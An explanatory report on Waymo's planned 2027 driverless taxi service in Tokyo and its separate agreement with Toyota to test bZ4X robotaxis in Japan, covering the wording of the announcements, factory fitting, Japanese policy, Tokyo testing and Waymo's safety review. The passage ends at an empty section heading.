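# Waymo's Entry into Japan with the Toyota bZ4X Robotaxi

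## What was announced for 2027, and by whom

Waymo, an American company that runs taxis with no human driver on board, intends to start carrying passengers in Tokyo in 2027. In September 2026 it agreed with the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO to prepare a commercial driverless service in the city. On 30 October Waymo and Toyota announced that they would begin testing a fleet of Toyota bZ4X electric cars, equipped with Waymo's driving system, in Japan during the same year. The companies have not promised to launch driverless Toyota taxis in 2027, although at least one news agency reported such a launch after the announcement. They did not name the car for the Tokyo service or say where in Japan they would test the bZ4X.

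### The four companies

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*, Waymo's text on the September agreement, the company serves 15 US cities, delivers more than half a million trips a week and has completed tens of millions of driverless trips in all. Waymo (2026) gave the same weekly figure in March, when it served 10 cities, but the figure is only a minimum, so it is hard to tell how much traffic the five newer cities have added. The network was still expanding in October, when Waymo (2026) reported that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could now hail a car. The company was also enlarging its service areas in five places, including Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, by almost 250 square miles in total.

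Tokyo was Waymo's first destination abroad. Waymo's *Partnering with Nihon Kotsu and GO on our first international road trip* (2024) presented the visit as a chance for its system to learn left-hand traffic and driving habits in a very dense city. Nihon Kotsu, whose drivers sit in Waymo's test cars, has run taxis in Tokyo for nearly a century. The Washington Examiner's *Toyota launches partnership with Waymo over self-driving taxis* describes it as Japan's largest taxi company. GO operates an app for hailing ordinary taxis.

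Toyota makes the bZ4X. Waymo is the only company in both the September and October agreements. Toyota is not a party to the September agreement, and Nihon Kotsu and GO are not parties to the October one.

### What "Level 4" means

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an automated system, with no human driver on board. The robotaxis for Japan are to operate at Level 4 on the driving automation scale of SAE, an engineering standards body. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set conditions and brings the car to safety by itself when those conditions end. A Level 3 system may instead hand the driving back to a person, who must be ready to take over, while a Level 5 system would not be limited to set conditions.

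A self-driving system's operational design domain is the area, roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which it is designed to drive. If heavy snow is outside that domain and starts to fall during a trip, a Level 4 car has to find a safe place to stop without a person's help. Passengers mostly notice the geographic limit. In Las Vegas, for example, they can ride anywhere within Waymo's 24-square-mile service area.

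A Level 4 service can be a shuttle that runs one fixed loop in dry weather or a taxi that covers most of a city day and night, so the label alone does not show how useful a service will be. For Japan, the size of the operating domain matters at least as much as the level, and the companies have published very little about it.

Waymo's own system, the Waymo Driver, consists of sensors, a computer and software. It goes into a base vehicle that another company has designed, so Waymo can announce a Tokyo service without naming a car. The electric Jaguars it now tests there and the bZ4X are two base vehicles for the Waymo Driver.

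### The two agreements side by side

Toyota (2026) published the October announcement jointly with Waymo. It differs from the September agreement on nearly every point a future passenger would ask about.

| | Waymo, Nihon Kotsu and GO | Waymo and Toyota |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 14 September 2026 | 30 October 2026 |
| Aim for 2027 | First driverless trips for the public | Initial operations to test and validate the car |
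| Place | Tokyo | Japan, no city named |
| Car | Not named | Toyota bZ4X |
| Fleet | An initial fleet, growing to around 100 | No number |
| How to book | GO app or Waymo app | Through Waymo's ride-hailing service, no details |
| Stated conditions | Approval by the authorities; validation of the technology and of joint operations | None |
| Later plans | Gradual growth across key Tokyo neighbourhoods | United Kingdom, then other Waymo markets |

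In September, the three companies formally agreed to go ahead with preparations for a commercial service in 2027, according to ケータイ Watch's *Waymoの無人タクシー、東京で2027年商用化へ* (2026). Waymo says it intends to open the service that year, subject to approval from national and local authorities and the outcome of its own validation. In mid-September the partners were still working with government ministries to obtain the permits and licences. If the permits come late, or if Waymo is not satisfied with the test results, the opening could slip into 2028 without contradicting the companies' announcements.

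They were more definite about the kind of service. It is to run around the clock, and users of the GO app will be able to choose between a conventional taxi and a Waymo. Hiroshi Nakajima, GO's president, called it "a full commercial service", so the planned end product is not a free trial for selected guests. The technology writer 石井 (2026) reported in *自動運転タクシーが2027年いよいよ東京を走る｢Waymo｣日本交通､GOが描く商用化への道* that fares would stay as they are now.

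Waymo did not say when its fleet would reach 100 cars or how many it would have at launch. News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*, which draws on the broadcaster TBS, also says the fleet will reach about 100 "eventually". A service that opened in December 2027 with a handful of cars would still match the announcement.

In April 2025, Toyota and Waymo reached a preliminary agreement "to explore a collaboration", with a new vehicle platform among its aims (Toyota, 2025). Eighteen months later, they had settled on a model, a factory (Toyota's Takaoka plant) and a year. That is real progress, but testing is the only step they have clearly scheduled for 2027.

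To fulfil the September plan by 31 December 2027, Waymo would need to have carried members of the public through Tokyo with nobody in the driver's seat, in any make of car. The October plan would require some bZ4Xs with the Waymo Driver to be in testing on Japanese roads by the same date. Those tests could have a trained person on board and no passengers, since the companies do not specify that the first bZ4X operations will be driverless. Waymo and its partners could therefore meet both targets without any passenger having ridden in a driverless Toyota.

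### Toyota's two releases and the Jiji report

Part of the confusion comes from differences between the English and Japanese wording of the 30 October release. In the body of the English version, the companies "will begin initial operations to test and validate" the fleet, which makes testing the purpose of the operations. The matching sentence in Toyota's *トヨタ自動車とWaymo、安全な交通社会とすべての人の移動の自由に向け、自動運転分野における協業を拡大* (2026) has 試験・検証を含む初期運行, "initial operation including testing and validation", which makes testing one part of the operations. The rest could be passenger service, though the companies do not mention any passengers for 2027.

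The subtitles make stronger claims than the text beneath them. In the English subtitle, the companies will "begin scaling" the fleet in Japan in 2027, which suggests expanding something that already works. In the Japanese one, they will begin 運行 (*unkō*, "operation"), without any mention of tests. *Unkō* is the ordinary term for running buses and trains, so a Japanese reader who reads only the subtitle could reasonably think it means a service open to the public.

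Jiji Press, a Japanese news agency, went further than either subtitle, reporting in *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* (2026) that Toyota "will launch the first driverless taxis in Japan in 2027". Jiji reported a launch, where the releases described the start of testing. It also presented Toyota as the company launching the taxis, with Waymo as its partner, although both releases describe the service as Waymo's. Finally, it omitted a qualification to "first", which Toyota and Waymo claimed only for a service with cars built in Japan.

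Moon (2026), in *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan*, reported only that testing would start, which is what the English body text supports. Jiji's version is closer to the Japanese subtitle. The safest reading is what all the versions share, that the bZ4X will begin some form of operation in Japan in 2027, including tests. The Japanese wording allows for a public launch of the Toyota that year, but nobody has committed to one.

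### In what sense a Japanese first

Both plans have been described as a "first", but in different senses. News On Japan reports that the September partners aim to open Japan's first commercial driverless taxi service. That claim covers only commercial taxis. 石井 made the broader claim that this is the country's first attempt to commercialise Level 4. That is too broad if it includes small shuttles and buses, since the town of Eiheiji in Fukui Prefecture began a Level 4 passenger service with electric carts in May 2023. The new feature in Tokyo would be a car that passengers can call and take to a destination of their choice within its service area.

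The Toyota claim is narrower, and its English wording is ambiguous. The companies call their partnership a milestone in expanding the country's "first fully autonomous ride-hailing service using high-volume, domestically manufactured vehicles". This could mean that Japan's first driverless service will expand by using Japanese cars, in which case the service would already exist when the bZ4X joined it. It could also mean that the service will be the first in Japan to use such cars. The English subtitle and the Japanese text both favour the second meaning. In Japanese, the companies describe a big step towards *realising* such a service and don't mention expanding one.

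Both claims can come true. If the Tokyo service opens with Jaguars, it could be Japan's first driverless taxi service, and a later bZ4X service could be the first to use mass-produced cars built in Japan. "Domestically manufactured" refers to the vehicle and the fitting of Waymo's hardware at the Takaoka plant, not to the driving system, which is American.

Competitors could take either title. Automotive World's *TIER IV and Newmo partner on made-in-Japan robotaxi service* reports that TIER IV, which develops open-source software for automated driving, and the mobility startup Newmo plan to commercialise robotaxis in Japan. If they or another company launched a service before Waymo did, the Tokyo service would lose its title. Toyota might keep its own, depending on which car the competitor used.

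### What the companies have left open

The most basic missing detail is where the bZ4X will run. News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*, based on a report by the Japanese broadcaster CBC Television, says the companies had not yet decided this and would consider the first service areas and operating conditions in the following months. They had therefore announced a Level 4 car for Japan before settling its operational design domain there. Hiroki Nakajima, Toyota's executive vice president (not the Nakajima who heads GO), spoke of bringing freedom of mobility to "as many regions as possible", which sounds like an ambition beyond Tokyo, but he did not name a region.

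Tokyo is still the obvious candidate. Waymo has been testing in seven of its wards since April 2025, and Nihon Kotsu can look after cars there. The Toyota releases describe the bZ4X as a vehicle for Waymo's ride-hailing service, and the only such service planned in Japan so far is in Tokyo. This is an inference from the two announcements, and the companies have not made the connection themselves.

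They have also given no production figure. The Japanese term corresponding to "high-volume" is 量産車, which means a mass-produced car. It describes the ordinary bZ4X from which the robotaxi derives, not the number of robotaxis Toyota would build. It is also not known how many, if any, of the roughly 100 cars planned for Tokyo would be Toyotas.

Based on the announced dates, Waymo seems more likely to open the Tokyo service with Jaguars and then add the bZ4X or switch to it later. The Jaguars will have had about two years of supervised testing on Tokyo streets by the spring of 2027, while the bZ4X is only due to begin initial operations at some point that year. To carry the first passengers, the bZ4X would have to start early and complete validation within months, which would be easier if the service opened late. Waymo may have good reasons to want to launch with the bZ4X, since a right-hand-drive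 car built in Japan would suit the market.

News from November and early December 2026 does not appear to have settled any of this. Pappas (2026), in *Waymo's Next Driverless Taxi Is A Factory-Built Toyota bZ*, wrote on 3 November that the car would be a platform for "future Waymo builds". That wording is consistent with Toyotas arriving either when the service opens or later.

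## The bZ4X as a robotaxi, and Toyota's part in it

Toyota will build the bZ4X robotaxi and install Waymo's hardware at the same plant, Takaoka in Toyota City. Waymo's other vehicles usually leave the carmaker's factory finished and get their sensors and computer somewhere else. The arrangement could help Waymo add cars more quickly, and it lets Toyota enter the robotaxi business without waiting for a driving system of its own. It is also relevant to a dispute about industrial policy, because Japan's government wants automated vehicles soon but does not want foreign companies to control the technology inside them.

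### Fitting the hardware at the car factory

The Jaguar I-PACE is the clearest example of Waymo's usual method. Jaguar delivered complete electric cars, and Waymo converted them with the manufacturer Magna at a plant in Mesa, Arizona. According to Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025), the commercial fleet had passed 1,500 vehicles by May 2025. Waymo had already received its last delivery from Jaguar but planned to convert over 2,000 more I-PACEs by the end of 2026, so it must have had a large stock of unconverted cars.

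Converting a finished car generally means opening it up again to run power and data cables behind trim that another factory has just installed, and finding room for sensors and a computer that the original designers did not plan for. At Takaoka, Toyota could do much of this before closing up the body, and the cars would not have to go to another plant for the rest.

Factory fitting could also make the cars more alike, which may matter more than the labour it saves. An automated system needs the exact position and angle of each sensor to combine their readings. If a camera points half a degree off, the system will misplace a pedestrian 100 metres away by almost a metre. Software can correct such errors, but cars built on one line with identical brackets should need smaller corrections.

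How much Toyota gains depends on whether staff add the sensors to complete cars in a separate workshop, which Toyota has not disclosed. In English, Toyota promises to do everything "under one roof", while its Japanese text places the whole sequence at the same plant. Either wording would fit a separate workshop, in which case the main saving would be in transport.

It is also unclear how far the robotaxi will share a production line with ordinary cars. ClubAlfa's *Toyota's robotaxi gamble*, from an Italian car site, reports that Toyota builds the bZ4X for world markets at a different plant, Motomachi. If that is still right, Takaoka may have to build the base car as well as install the sensors.

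Toyota has published no price, hardware cost or annual output for the robotaxi. The nearest figures are for Waymo's American operation. *A New Phase for Waymo's Self-Driving System*, a blog post by the vendor EVDANCE, describes a plant near Phoenix that is preparing to assemble tens of thousands of hardware kits a year. The post also mentions a planned fleet of about 3,500 cars, which matches the sum of Waymo's own figures of 1,500 and 2,000. The kit figure is less certain, but if it is correct, the hardware for Takaoka could well come from Arizona, since Toyota mentions only installing it.

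The bZ4X joins three other vehicles, which Herger (2026), in *Waymo and Toyota Announce Robotaxi Partnership*, lists as Waymo's current platforms.

| Vehicle | Maker | Type | Where Waymo's hardware goes in | Waymo Driver generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-PACE | Jaguar | SUV | Mesa, Arizona, after delivery | Before the sixth |
| Ojai | Zeekr (China) | Minivan | Normally after the car factory | Sixth |
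| Ioniq 5 | Hyundai (South Korea) | Crossover | Normally after the car factory | Sixth |
| bZ4X | Toyota | SUV | Takaoka, where Toyota also builds the car | Not stated |

The entries for the Ojai and the Ioniq 5 are based on the general practice Pappas describes, and Waymo has said it designed the Mesa plant to handle new vehicles with the sixth-generation system. InsideEVs' *Waymo's Wild-Looking Chinese Van Is Ready For Prime Time* describes that system as cheaper, smaller and much more capable than the hardware on the Jaguar. So Waymo was already cutting costs through the hardware, and any saving at Takaoka would add to those savings.

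Each model Waymo adds needs its own sensor layout and spare parts, and Waymo has to validate its system again on each one. But using several models makes Waymo less dependent on any one supplier, and it has already had a supplier stop delivering. The Ojai carries a different risk because its manufacturer is Chinese and the United States has restricted Chinese technology in connected cars. A Japanese supplier would reduce both risks, although Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, named only the safety, reliability and quality of Toyota's vehicles as reasons for the choice.

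### What the car offers as a taxi

In the pictures Toyota released, Pappas found sensors on the roof, both bumpers, the front fenders, the tailgate and the rear spoiler. The rest of the bodywork comes from the standard bZ4X. Low-mounted sensors can cover the ground close to the car, which the roof and bonnet hide from a roof-mounted sensor.

Toyota does not identify the individual sensors. Waymo's latest hardware combines cameras, lidar and radar, and Briefly's *Waymo's Most Advanced Self-Driving System Hits The Road* mentions a view in all directions and several fallback options. Cameras capture colour, which the system needs for traffic lights and signs. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark. Radar measures the speed of other vehicles directly, and its radio waves pass through rain and fog better than light does. The computer merges the readings, predicts what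 nearby road users will do, and then steers and brakes. The bZ4X probably has some combination of these sensors, but the companies have not said how many it has or which generation of the Waymo Driver it will carry.

The base car is the facelifted Japanese version, with the steering wheel on the right. In left-hand traffic, this position makes it easier to see past the vehicle in front, which helps the people who will sometimes sit behind the wheel, such as test staff or a technician moving a stranded car. It makes little difference to the software. Britain, the next market on Toyota's list, also drives on the left, so the same layout would work in both countries.

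Automatic doors are important for a robotaxi because if the last passenger leaves a door open, the car could be stuck at the kerb until somebody arrives to shut it. In an ordinary Japanese taxi, the driver opens and closes the rear door from the front seat, and many passengers never touch it. The power liftgate addresses a similar problem at the back, though passengers will still have to lift their own suitcases.

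Toyota promises generous rear legroom but gives no measurement. It also advertises greater accessibility, but the features it lists would mainly help people who can step into a car on their own. They do not include a ramp or a wheelchair space. Toyota's JPN Taxi, a tall cab common in Tokyo, has a ramp, so a passenger in a wheelchair could find the robotaxi harder to use.

The robotaxi's range is also unpublished. For the production model, Pappas gives a 74.7 kWh battery and a maximum range of 505 km under the WLTP test, which European regulators use, or 406 km under the stricter American test. The robotaxi's range will be shorter because its sensors and computer draw power even when the car is stopped. If they use one kilowatt and the car averages 15 km/h in city traffic, they consume an extra kilowatt-hour every 15 km, and the 406 km range falls to about 300 km. That is still 20 hours of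 driving. Heating and air conditioning would reduce the range further, but on these assumptions one long charge a day might be nearly enough.

Charging could be the harder part of running a service around the clock. A car cannot earn fares while it charges, and somebody has to plug it in. Charging all the cars during the same quiet hour would also require many more chargers than staggering their charging. Toyota and Waymo have not described charging arrangements for the bZ4X.

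### From the April 2025 agreement to the bZ4X

The bZ4X is less ambitious than the new vehicle platform that Toyota and Waymo named as one of their aims in April 2025. In Reuters' *Toyota, Waymo explore collaboration to speed up self-driving tech* (2025), a Waymo spokesperson said Toyota would build the platform and Waymo would use it in its fleet. But according to Transport Topics' *Toyota Starts Collaboration on Autonomous Cars With Waymo*, the partners disclosed no terms and were still working out what products might follow.

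The vehicle that followed was an adapted bZ4X, a model Toyota has sold since 2022. The October announcement does not mention a new platform. The partners may regard the modified bZ4X as that platform, or they may still intend to design a vehicle from scratch. An existing model already has a supply chain and a repair network, which probably makes a 2027 start easier.

There is less evidence of progress on privately owned cars. Toyota wrote in 2025 that Waymo was beginning to adapt parts of its technology for them. In October 2026 it wrote only that the companies would "continue to explore the future of autonomous driving technology" for such cars. Pappas took this to mean active research on putting Waymo's system into privately owned Toyotas. That may be what the companies intend, but the sentence does not commit them to using Waymo's system.

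Waymo and Toyota both worried about mixing human and automated driving, but they responded differently. According to Automotive News' *Toyota and Waymo tie-up could reshape the self-driving tech landscape* (2025), Waymo's engineers became alarmed in the early days when people fell asleep while the system was driving, and the company then concentrated on systems that left no role for a human driver. Toyota's Guardian system instead left the person in charge and stepped in only in an emergency. A joint product for private buyers would require at least one of the companies to move away from its original approach.

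A self-driving private car is also harder to support than a robotaxi. Waymo can keep its taxis inside a chosen area and inspect them at a depot, while a private owner expects to drive anywhere and may leave a sensor dirty for weeks. Augustin Wegscheider of Boston Consulting Group told Automotive News that Level 4 driving in privately owned cars was still far off, and he thought it made sense for carmakers to find partners instead of building everything themselves.

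Woven by Toyota, the carmaker's software subsidiary, has an even vaguer part. Woven by Toyota's *Driving the Future of Autonomous Mobility Forward* (2025) anticipated "a key enabling role" for it. The October release mentions the subsidiary only in a plan to explore how Waymo's operating experience might make roads safer for other people, not in connection with building or running the robotaxi.

The companies have not yet announced the commercial terms either, so Toyota might sell the cars outright, lease them or take a share of the fares. If it sold them outright, Toyota would receive a single payment for each car, however much Waymo later earned with it.

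### Toyota's other investments

Waymo is one of several automated-driving companies that Toyota works with. Automotive News reported that by the 2025 agreement, Toyota had backed the Chinese developer Pony.ai, the American robotaxi startup May Mobility and the self-driving truck company Aurora. May Mobility was using Toyota's Sienna minivan in commercial service and had started a project in Japan with the e-Palette, a shuttle that Toyota designed for automated driving.

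Toyota's investment in Pony.ai has produced another bZ4X robotaxi. According to ClubAlfa, the version on Chinese streets comes from GAC Toyota, a joint venture with the Guangzhou carmaker GAC. The bZ4X can therefore carry driving systems from competing developers. That should give Toyota some bargaining power with Waymo, although switching systems would require new hardware and another round of testing and approval.

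Wegscheider considered it sensible for a carmaker to place several bets at once, particularly across different regions. Toyota has good reason to do so in the robotaxi business, since a company that supplies vehicles to several developers loses less if one of them fails. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, told Automotive News in 2025 that nobody had yet found a business model that worked. General Motors had closed its robotaxi division, Cruise, the previous autumn.

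Toyota also reportedly plans to release cars with its own driving AI from 2028. That software could compete with Waymo's for use in private Toyotas, which might explain why the October announcement is so noncommittal about them. A system for private cars would not necessarily be good enough to run a driverless taxi, so Toyota could still need Waymo or another partner for that.

### Japan's targets and the worry about foreign control

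The government set out its interest in the matter in *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (Mobility Roadmap 2026), which its digital society council (デジタル社会推進会議) adopted in July 2026. The car industry and related trades employ 5.59 million people in Japan, about 8% of the workforce, and cars make up about 16% of exports. Japanese carmakers sold roughly 24 million vehicles worldwide in 2024, about 25% of the global market.

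The government wants a similar share of automated-vehicle sales in the 2030s, according to a draft investment plan it presented in June. That would preserve Japan's current position as buyers move to automated vehicles. A transport plan that the cabinet adopted in January adds a domestic target of 10,000 automated service vehicles by 2030. Japan is far from that target, with only 12 permits for Level 4 operation issued by May 2026. The 100 or so cars that Waymo and its partners eventually want in Tokyo would supply about 1% of it.

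デジタル社会推進会議 also warns that letting foreign companies lead in the technology could result in cyberattacks through vehicles, the loss of important data to other countries, weaker economic security and a larger digital trade deficit. To prevent this, it calls for a stronger domestic base and 技術主権 ("technological sovereignty").

The same document describes the Toyota–Waymo partnership without disapproval, as one of a growing number of deals between carmakers and software companies, alongside Nissan's work with the British developer Wayve. The council expects such deals to bring automated driving to market faster. It also calls for cooperation with like-minded countries that are ahead of Japan, so that more automated cars get onto the road and collect driving data. The council seems to accept foreign help as a way to catch up, while objecting to permanent dependence on it.

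Japan's 25% sales target counts vehicles, so the Toyota-built bZ4X should count towards it even if an American company wrote the driving software. Exports to Britain and other Waymo markets would also help, and News On Japan sees Takaoka as a manufacturing base for an international robotaxi market. Toyota would also gain experience building cars for Level 4, which it could later use with another driving system.

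The data problem remains largely unsolved. The roadmap relies heavily on "end-to-end" driving, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to control. Training such a model takes huge amounts of varied driving data, and the council says Japanese trials are too small to supply it. A Waymo fleet in Japan would collect much useful data, but presumably for Waymo's own use. The partners have agreed only to explore how lessons from Waymo's operations could improve safety, and they have published no agreement on who may keep or reuse the recordings.

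Building the car in Japan does not remove the security worry either. Toyota can check the hardware during installation, but software updates keep changing the driving system after the car leaves the plant. If Waymo withdrew from Japan or its system had to stop for another reason, Toyota would have a fleet of electric cars that could no longer work as robotaxis. The effect on digital trade depends on the undisclosed terms, though any fee for the driving system would presumably go to the United States.

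The government's two numerical targets do not specify how much of this dependence is acceptable. Welcoming Waymo could help the government reach 10,000 vehicles sooner, and Toyota could add to Japan's share of world sales by building cars for Waymo, even if no Japanese company develops a competitive driving system. The roadmap also supports domestic development, with help for computing power and shared data. That effort would probably benefit more from access to the data from Waymo's Japanese trips than from having the sensors installed in Toyota City.

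## How Waymo has tested in Tokyo, and what must happen before the car runs empty

Waymo's Jaguars have been on Tokyo streets since April 2025. At first Nihon Kotsu's drivers drove them, and later the Waymo Driver took control with a crew member ready to intervene. Waymo has not announced any trip there with nobody at the wheel. Before it makes one, it has to finish validating the system for Tokyo, pass its own safety review and obtain a permit. Waymo will have to repeat part of this work for the bZ4X even if it has completed it with the Jaguars.

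### From manual driving to supervised testing

Waymo announced the Tokyo project in December 2024. The first Jaguar I-PACEs were to arrive early in 2025, and the taxi company Nihon Kotsu would manage and service them, according to Silicon Republic's *Alphabet-owned Waymo to test robotaxis in Tokyo* (2024). In mid-April 2025, Nihon Kotsu's drivers began driving them manually through seven central wards, which The Robot Report's *Waymo to begin testing robotaxis on Tokyo public roads* (2025) lists as Minato, Shinjuku, Shibuya, Chiyoda, Chūō, Shinagawa and Kōtō.

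Manual driving gives Waymo a detailed map of each street and recordings of how local traffic behaves. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as an extra input alongside the sensors, which lets the onboard computer focus on anything new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

Supervised testing was to follow once the mapping was complete, but Nicole Gavel, Waymo's head of business development, would not say when that would be (Leussink, 2025, *Waymo to begin data collection in Tokyo with driver-operated test rides*). Waymo does not appear to have announced the start of supervised testing at the time. In October 2025, after Japan's transport minister had ridden in a driverless car in San Francisco, Waymo (2025) wrote only that it was adapting its technology to Tokyo. By 27 March 2026, when Waymo held a briefing for motoring journalists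 in Tokyo, the system was driving with Nihon Kotsu crew behind the wheel. In September Waymo wrote that its cars had driven this way "over the past year".

Supervised testing therefore probably began in the autumn or winter of 2025. By the spring of 2027 the Jaguars will have spent two years in Tokyo, but the system will have been driving them for perhaps 15 to 18 months.

The only fleet figure comes from EVMagz, which reported 25 Jaguars for the first phase. The companies do not seem to have published a newer number, or the distance driven in Tokyo, the number of crew takeovers, or any crashes. The distance would mainly show how much effort Waymo has put into testing. If all 25 cars drove 100 km every day for a year, they would cover about 900,000 km, compared with the 300 million driverless kilometres Waymo had driven in the United States by March. A test on that scale can reveal where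 Tokyo differs from American cities, but it is much too small to measure how often the system would seriously injure somebody. The number of takeovers would be more informative, although it also depends on how nervous the crew is.

Waymo may have hoped to open sooner. According to *Will Tokyo Be Waymo's First Toyota Market?*, published in the industry newsletter The Road to Autonomy, chief product officer Saswat Panigrahi said at the March briefing that a Tokyo launch could be ready in a few months, which the newsletter took to mean July or August 2026. The newsletter only paraphrases him, so it is unclear whether he meant the technology or the whole service, including permits.

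### What is different about driving in Tokyo

Traffic in Japan drives on the left, so the system has to handle oncoming cars, slow traffic and turning vehicles on the opposite side from the one it learned in America. This is probably not the hardest adjustment, because every street in Tokyo follows the same rule.

Side streets are less predictable. Many have no pavement, so people walk in the road with at most a painted line between them and the traffic. On a wide American road, a car should slow down sharply for a person standing in the road. A taxi that did this in a Tokyo back street would hardly move, but it still has to notice when a pedestrian is about to step sideways. Where two vehicles meet and there is room for only one, one of them has to pull into a gap or reverse, usually after the drivers negotiate briefly with gestures and headlights.

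Cyclists add to the difficulty because they use both the road and some pavements and can switch between them with little warning. Delivery vans often block the left lane, and the system must distinguish a parked van, which it should pass, from one waiting in a queue, which it should stay behind. Near the big stations, people may fill a crossing for the whole green phase, leaving a turning car little or no time to get through.

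Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing downwards, many traffic lights are horizontal, and a green arrow beneath a red light allows traffic to move only in the direction of the arrow. Most American states let drivers turn right on red after stopping, but the equivalent left turn is generally illegal in Japan, so the system can't apply the American rule there.

In September Waymo described its cars as "confidently navigating narrow neighborhood roads" and moving safely through dense crowds. It gave no measurements to support this, such as how often the cars got stuck.

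### A right turn across oncoming traffic

A right turn in Tokyo mirrors an American left turn, which Waymo's cars make constantly. Suppose a taxi is waiting to turn right in the middle of a junction, with a green light but no arrow. Traffic is coming the other way, and people are crossing the street it is turning into.

The system's sensors give it the colour of the signal and the positions and speeds of nearby objects. Here, a van opposite, waiting to make its own right turn, blocks the view of the lane beside it. The system must treat that lane as unknown, not empty. Japanese drivers use the name サンキュー事故 ("thank-you accident") for a crash in which an oncoming driver stops to let somebody turn and a motorcycle comes through beside the stopped car.

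Next, the system has to predict what every road user will do over the following seconds. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a talk on Waymo's research, Vanhoucke compares this to a conversation in which movements are words, paths are sentences, and each road user responds to the others. If the system predicted each path separately, it could predict that an oncoming car and a cyclist will pass through the same spot at the same moment. If it predicts the paths together, it can include the car slowing for the cyclist, which may open a gap for the taxi.

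The taxi must then decide whether the gap in oncoming traffic is long enough. A car approaching at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in the five seconds the taxi might need to clear the junction. Adding a two-second margin brings the gap needed to nearly 100 metres. The crossing at the far end must also be clear when the taxi reaches it, or the taxi will have to stop across the oncoming lane. Often the best choice is to edge forward, wait for the oncoming traffic to stop as the lights change, and finish the turn.

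Before the car moves, a separate validation layer checks the proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. This check will not help much if the sensors failed to detect a motorcycle.

### The Waymo Foundation Model and a simulated city

The system that handles this turn is a smaller version of the Waymo Foundation Model, a large AI model for understanding and predicting traffic. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar readings so the car can react immediately. The slow part is a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts how other road users will move and generates possible paths for the car.

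Engineers can train the whole model at once, as in the end-to-end approach that Japan's mobility roadmap favours. The model differs from a pure end-to-end system because it produces an explicit record of objects, lanes and their attributes. The validation layer can check a path against that record, which would be much harder if the model produced only a steering command.

The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a large "teacher" model for each task and uses it to train a smaller "student". One student drives the car, while others run Waymo's simulator and its Critic, a program that checks recorded and simulated trips for poor driving. If the Critic flags a hesitant turn in Shinjuku, for example, Waymo can generate a better version of the turn, train the driving model on it and test the retrained model in simulation before using it on the road.

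Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". The Critic is a sensible precaution, but it, the Driver and the simulator all derive from the same Foundation Model and could share its mistakes. If the model is wrong about a type of vehicle common in Tokyo, the Critic may not flag the car's bad reaction to it. Nihon Kotsu's crews can catch some of these errors because they judge the driving independently.

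Simulation is useful for Tokyo only if the simulated traffic responds to the taxi. In a simple replay, a recorded motorcycle follows its old path even if the taxi has moved into it, but in Waymo's closed-loop simulation the rider can brake or swerve. Waymo also has a generative system, the Waymo World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and produces matching camera and lidar data (Waymo, 2026). Engineers can use it to change the weather, lighting, road layout or behaviour of other road users. For example, they could test the right turn above at night, in rain, with the motorcycle arriving half a second earlier.

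In London, Waymo ran closed-course tests and drove tens of thousands of miles manually, then trained its system in a simulated version of the city (Waymo, 2026, reported in April). Closed courses let staff stage dangerous events, such as a dummy running out from behind a van, without putting anyone at risk. Waymo has not published a comparable account for Tokyo. At the March briefing it mentioned "virtual training grounds", so it is presumably simulating Tokyo too. It is not known how closely the simulated cyclists and pedestrians resemble real ones.

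### The readiness review

Even with good test results, Waymo must conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable before it puts a car on the road. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. All nine authors worked at Waymo. The review has twelve criteria, ranging from cybersecurity to the monitoring of cars already in service. The table lists four that Tokyo seems particularly likely to affect. The last column is an inference from the criteria, since Waymo has not published its Tokyo review.

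| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | What it would need for Tokyo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crash rates against a suitable human benchmark | A benchmark that reflects Tokyo's drivers and streets |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Limits suited to streets where one stopped car blocks everybody |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law, translated into testable requirements | A new set of requirements from Japanese law |
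| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Many more close passes at low speed |

Waymo uses data from supervised driving to predict crash rates. When a crew member brakes to avoid a cyclist, for example, Waymo can simulate what would have happened if the system had kept driving. It includes the result in its estimate, along with actual collisions and near misses. Waymo may also use data from earlier versions of its system where they remain relevant, so American driving can inform the estimate for Tokyo.

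An owner for each testing method reports the results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve the launch. The board can also approve a launch with restrictions, such as limiting the total mileage, excluding dense fog or introducing the software to a few cars at a time. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them after a bad result. It doesn't combine the twelve criteria with a formula or rank any one above the rest, although a single event has blocked a deployment in the past.

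Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. This is the main weakness for outsiders. Without the targets or the Tokyo results, they cannot tell how close the cars are to passing. Japan's permit process is a separate check, but Waymo's own decision will rest largely on unpublished evidence.

After approval, Waymo normally begins driverless trips with its own employees. It did so in San Francisco in 2022, and in July 2026 Waymo (2026) announced the same approach for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Employees know they are helping to test a service, and the company can limit their trips while it watches for problems.

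This stage will probably matter a great deal in Tokyo. Waymo maintains that simulation and supervised driving cannot reproduce what happens when the system is fully in charge, partly because a person on board may smooth over an odd situation without realising it, for example by waving a pedestrian across. By that reasoning, Waymo will still be testing the system when it first runs empty cars in Tokyo.

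### What changes with the bZ4X

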